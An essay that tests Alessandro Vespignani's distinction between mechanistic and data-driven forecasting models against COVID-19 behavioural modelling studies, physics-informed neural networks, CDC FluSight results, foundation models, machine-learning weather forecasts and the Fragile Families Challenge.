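Causal inference, the set of methods for estimating what an action causes, is one alternative. A randomized trial can measure how well a vaccine works without equations for the immune system. When no trial is possible, researchers can compare places that adopted a policy with places that did not. Biggerstaff and colleagues report in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters of COVID-19* that Chinese cities that imposed travel bans before detecting their first case later had fewer cases than cities that waited.

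This is a good objection to the second premise, because past data do carry information about an intervention if something similar has happened before. The premise holds only for unprecedented changes, such as the closure of a city of 11 million people in January 2020.

One reply is that such comparisons are difficult in an epidemic. Cities that acted early may have been smaller or had fewer visitors from Wuhan, and a ban in one city also changes the number of cases in its neighbours, so they can't serve as an unaffected comparison group. Another reply is that an effect measured in one epidemic may not hold in the next. In the susceptible-infected-recovered model, a lasting 40 per cent cut in contacts reduces the share of the population infected by 31 percentage points when R0 is 2.5, but by only about 10 points, from 98 to 88 per cent, when R0 is 4.

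The two approaches work well together. A comparison of cities might show how much a policy reduces contacts, and researchers could then use a mechanistic model to estimate what that reduction would do in a different epidemic. The mechanistic model is not enough on its own, because its equations do not predict how much people will cut their contacts when schools close.

### When the mechanism is wrong

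A mechanistic model will also give a precise answer when its rules are wrong. Suppose that infections in a new epidemic double every 2.3 days, and two modellers fit the three equations to this early growth. One assumes that people are infectious for five days on average and gets an R0 of 2.5. The other assumes ten days and gets 4. Both models fit the data equally well, because early growth depends only on β − γ, which is 0.3 a day in both. But if people then cut their contacts by 40 per cent permanently, the first model predicts that 58 per cent of them will eventually be infected, and the second predicts 88 per cent. More case counts from the same weeks would not show which model is right, so the modellers would need data from patients on how long they are infectious.

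Chinazzi and colleagues faced this problem and repeated their analysis using values from 6 to 11 days for the average time between successive infections. R0 changed, but their results for the travel ban remained consistent, because the number of exported cases in the first weeks depends mainly on the growth rate. Their estimate of the ban's short-term effect is therefore more reliable than an estimate of the epidemic's final size would be.

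Other assumptions can matter more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of population movement on the spread of 2019-nCoV in China*, estimated that without the ban there would have been 118 per cent more cases in the following week. Chinazzi and colleagues found that the ban had reduced infections outside Wuhan by about 10 per cent by 31 January, so there would have been about 11 per cent more without it. The figures cover different places and count different things, but two officials who each read a different one of these studies would have formed very different views of the ban. The studies that Biggerstaff and colleagues collected agree more closely on delay, with estimates of two to three days within China.

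In his slides, Vespignani recommends comparing many models and combining their results. This shows where the models' assumptions differ, but it does not correct an error they all share. Sundar and colleagues suggest a partial test. Nobody can check a model's accuracy for policies that no government tried, but a model that has captured the real mechanism should forecast at least as well as its rivals under the policies that governments adopted. Many mechanistic models of COVID-19 failed this test in Sundar and colleagues' comparison. Passing it would not prove that a model's counterfactual predictions are right, as the example of the two modellers with identical early forecasts shows.

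### Hospital beds

Many decisions in an epidemic can be made without estimating how transmission would change under a different policy. Sundar and colleagues contrast lockdowns, which affect the spread of infection, with cancelling routine operations to free hospital beds, which barely affects it. A hospital manager deciding how many operations to cancel next week needs to know how many patients will arrive. If a data-driven model gives the best forecast, the manager has no reason to prefer a mechanistic one.

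Vespignani can accept this, since he describes statistical models in his slides as effective for forecasting short-term trends. The argument for mechanistic models applies again when the manager plans further ahead. Although hospital beds don't slow the disease, the number needed in three months depends on whether the government has closed schools by then and whether people have become more cautious.

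## How has his division held up against newer results?

In his 2019 book, Vespignani contrasts two kinds of predictive model, but his slides for the Italian parliament list four: mechanistic, statistical, machine learning and AI, and hybrid models, which combine a mechanistic core with parts learned from data. He recommends statistical models for short-term trends and credits hybrids with better accuracy and interpretability, but doesn't comment on machine learning. Another slide, headed "Non esiste una taglia unica" ("there is no single size"), lists forecasts of one to four weeks alongside scenarios of three months. So he still separates forecasts from scenarios, but he no longer assigns each to one kind of model.

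Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting*, sort hybrid models by how their parts fit together. In some, a program estimates the infection rate from data and passes it to a mechanistic model, or corrects the mechanistic model's errors afterwards. In others, a neural network trains on epidemics simulated by a mechanistic model. Rodríguez and colleagues also count ensembles, which pool the forecasts of several models, as hybrids, and list poor explainability as their main weakness. Vespignani's claim about interpretability therefore holds for only some hybrids, since an average of a mechanistic model and a neural network may forecast well without anyone knowing why.

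### Behaviour in the first Covid wave

Mechanistic models had trouble with people who become cautious without an order from the government. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, compared three ways of representing such changes. In Hibbert's news article, one of the models is data-driven and the other two are mechanistic. The study itself classes all three as mechanistic, because they share the same rules of infection, applied to ten age groups. They differ only in how contacts change:

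- The mobility model uses Google's records of how much people moved around. If movement falls by m per cent, the model multiplies the infection rate by (1 − m/100)², so halving movement leaves a quarter of the contacts. For a forecast, it keeps movement at its last recorded level.
- The cautious-group model moves susceptible people into a group with a lower risk of infection. They move faster when more deaths were reported the day before, and they can later drop their precautions.
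- The deaths-formula model multiplies the infection rate by 1/(1 + aD + bC), where D is the number of deaths reported the day before, C is the total so far, and a and b are fitted to the data.

Gozzi and colleagues fitted each model to weekly deaths in Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. They then tested the models' forecasts by fitting them to the data up to a given week, forecasting the next four weeks, and repeating this one week later. Their main score for forecasts, the weighted interval score, penalizes a forecast both for giving a wide range and for missing the outcome. The table divides each model's score by that of a baseline that repeats the latest value, so a ratio below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

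| Measure | Mobility | Cautious group | Deaths formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions where it fitted past deaths with the smallest average error | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Regions where it had the best interval score on past deaths | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Regions where it came first after a penalty for extra parameters | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Median forecast score relative to the baseline | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Share of forecasts that beat the baseline | 60% | nearly 70% | 58% |

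The cautious-group model did slightly better than the others overall. The mobility model had the best median forecast score in six of the nine regions, but its lead over the cautious-group model was statistically significant in only three. The cautious-group model had a significant lead in the other three regions. The penalty in the third row also helps the mobility model, because it counts only the numbers that the researchers had to fit and so leaves out the movement figures, which Google supplied. The cautious-group model was the least accurate of the three on the size and timing of the peak. All the forecasts used death counts that included later corrections, which real forecasters would not have had.

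Vespignani told Hibbert that the result was "a bit of a surprise". He thought a major advantage of the behavioural rules was that they account for people who changed their habits before any mandate. The study can't confirm this explanation, because none of its models separates voluntary caution from obedience to an order. For the same reason, a modeller could not remove the lockdown from the fitted rule to see what would have happened without it. Vespignani most wants mechanistic models for questions like this, which a better forecast score does not answer.

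The study does show that a measured quantity can be a worse guide than a rule. In Bogotá and Gauteng, people moved around less in early 2020 because of emergency measures elsewhere in the world. In the mobility model, the epidemic therefore started to shrink in March or April, but actual cases and deaths kept rising.

The models also gave different estimates of how transmissible the disease was. In Santiago, R0 was 4.20 in the mobility model and 1.87 in the cautious-group model, though their average errors on past deaths were almost the same. In the simple susceptible-infected-recovered model, with no change in behaviour, those values would mean that 98 or 76 per cent of people eventually catch the disease, so an official who asked for a worst case would get very different answers. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* makes a related criticism of standard models, most of which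 keep contacts constant and so misjudge both how transmissible a disease is and how many people it will infect.

Models that represent behaviour explicitly also did better in a newer comparison. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (2026) tests a model in which people respond to rising case numbers but gradually get used to them. This model fitted Covid data better than a mobility-based model and a baseline model in all seven regions studied, from Florida to Tokyo, even after a penalty for complexity. The mobility-based model beat the baseline in only two regions. These results are fits to past data rather than forecasts.

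### A neural network that follows the equations

Rama, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, tested a hybrid against a mechanistic model built on the same equations. A physics-informed neural network is a network whose training penalizes it for breaking known equations. Its training minimizes

total error = error on the data + α × violation of the equations

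where α sets how strictly the equations bind. Rama and colleagues trained the network once, on simulated epidemics, so that it could quickly produce the epidemic curve for any R0 in a given range. Each week they looked for the values of R0 that best matched the data so far, and read the next four weeks off the resulting curves. The mechanistic model instead ran many simulations with chance events in them, and kept those closest to the data.

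They tested both on two synthetic epidemics, with R0 of 1.5 and 2.0, and on deaths in London's first Covid wave. Each error below is the average absolute error divided by that of a baseline that repeats the latest value. The last two columns show how often the outcome fell inside the range that should have contained it 90 per cent of the time.

| Epidemic | Network's error | Mechanistic model's error | Network's range | Mechanistic model's range |
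|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, R0 = 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 55% | 100% |
| Synthetic, R0 = 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% | 100% |
| London, 2020 | 2.53 | 3.58 | 39% | 44% |

The mechanistic model was slightly more accurate on the synthetic epidemics, and the network's prediction ranges were far too narrow. This test was easy for both because the equations they relied on had also generated the data. In London, the network had lower errors than the mechanistic model, but both did much worse than the baseline. Around the peak, they overestimated deaths about twofold one week ahead and four- to sevenfold three or four weeks ahead.

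Rama and colleagues had deliberately left out interventions and mobility to test how well each method could predict from death counts alone. With contacts held constant, neither could account for a recent lockdown. Repeating last week's figure was a safer guess than projecting the epidemic forward as if people had not already begun to reduce their contacts.

Rama and colleagues suggest that the network may have done less badly because it is flexible enough to follow a real epidemic that departs from the equations. One reason to doubt this is that the network had trained only on simulated epidemics, so it had learned nothing from real ones that the mechanistic model lacked. The two methods also used different measures of fit to past data. When Rama and colleagues used only the last five weeks of data and weighted them equally, the network's errors fell by 5 to 16 per cent, while the mechanistic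 model's hardly changed. The gap between the two in London may therefore be due as much to the fitting as to the network, and it comes from a single wave.

Gozzi and colleagues had forecast the same wave in London, where all three of their models beat a similar baseline. The two studies differ in fitting procedures and model details, so their scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that leaving out behaviour hurt the forecasts more than choosing the worse of Rama and colleagues' two methods. This supports Vespignani's interest in mechanisms, but it also shows that the basic equations of infection help little with forecasting when the most important mechanism is missing.

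### Ten winters of flu forecasts

The longest test comes from FluSight, the CDC's flu-forecasting contest, in which teams submit forecasts before the outcome is known. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) compared statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models over ten seasons between 2014 and 2025. No type was consistently best. In the six seasons when teams forecast doctor visits, statistical models generally beat both mechanistic and machine-learning models. In the four later seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, Hines and colleagues found no consistent differences between the types.

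Results from the early seasons support what Vespignani's slides say about statistical models and short-term trends. They give less support to the idea that understanding how flu spreads should by itself improve next week's forecast, and they don't favour machine learning either. The CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to do better, which suggests that practice with the data helps whatever the type of model.

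Vespignani has worked this way himself. He co-wrote *Collaborative forecasting of influenza-like illness in Italy* (Fiandrino, Bizzotto and colleagues, 2025), which describes Influcast, Italy's first hub for pooling flu forecasts. Five teams contributed eight models over 20 rounds in the winter of 2023–24. Gozzi and colleagues likewise found that a combination of their three behavioural models usually beat any one of them.

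Foundation models, a newer alternative, are large neural networks that developers train on broad collections of data before anyone applies them to a particular problem. In *Foundation models for time series forecasting and policy evaluation*, Kalahasti, Faucher and colleagues tested five of them on diseases including flu, chickenpox and dengue, and found them accurate over short horizons. This result bears on the condition that a forecaster needs many comparable past cases. An outbreak that is a few weeks old has produced little data, but a network trained on thousands of other rising and falling curves may be able to forecast it anyway.

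Kalahasti and colleagues also used the models to estimate the effect of tighter Covid restrictions, which is even more clearly a task that Vespignani assigns to mechanistic models. A network can produce such an estimate without a term for contacts, but it has little relevant data to learn from when no government has tried the measure.

Good scores for learned forecasters also call for caution. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *SpatialEpiBench*, point out that researchers often split a dataset once by date, train on the earlier part and test on the later, which is not how anyone forecasts in real time. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (2026) sets out a plan for building foundation models specifically for disease and presents them as a complement to existing efforts, not a replacement.

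### Weather without the equations

Weather forecasting is a harder case for Vespignani. He compared his epidemic models to weather models in 2018, when national weather services made their forecasts by solving the equations of the atmosphere. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on weather records from 1979 to 2017. It beat the leading physical forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, each combining a height, a number of days ahead and a quantity such as temperature. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces that physical forecast, put its own machine-learning model into daily service in February 2025 and runs it alongside the physical one.

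A forecaster therefore doesn't need explicit equations to predict even a very complicated physical system, though the learned models still rely on the equations in two ways. They train on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather in which a physical model fills the gaps between observations. Raw station readings alone from those decades would have given them much less to train on. The models also usually start each forecast from an estimate of the current atmosphere that a physical model helped produce.

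Tests on extreme weather show more clearly what the networks have learned. In 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and their co-workers reported that they had removed all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from a network's training data and then tested it on category 5 storms. Its forecasts were consistently too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could forecast them there, using what it had learned from strong storms in the other basins.

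The atmosphere also meets the conditions for forecasting from past data far better than epidemics do, because it has decades of detailed records and its physical laws don't change. The success of learned weather models shows that equations aren't the only way to forecast a complex system, and it fits Vespignani's own examples of when past data are enough.

### Predicting individual lives

His claim that 90 per cent of what we do is easily foreseeable has held up less well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was about fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, collected from the child's birth to the age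 of nine.

Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average for every family. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and hardship and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression using four variables chosen by a researcher who knew the field did almost as well as the best machine learning models.

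This shows how a figure like Vespignani's can mislead, though it does not strictly contradict him, since he may have had daily routines in mind. If 6 per cent of families are evicted, a program that predicts no evictions will be right 94 per cent of the time but will not identify any family about to lose its home.
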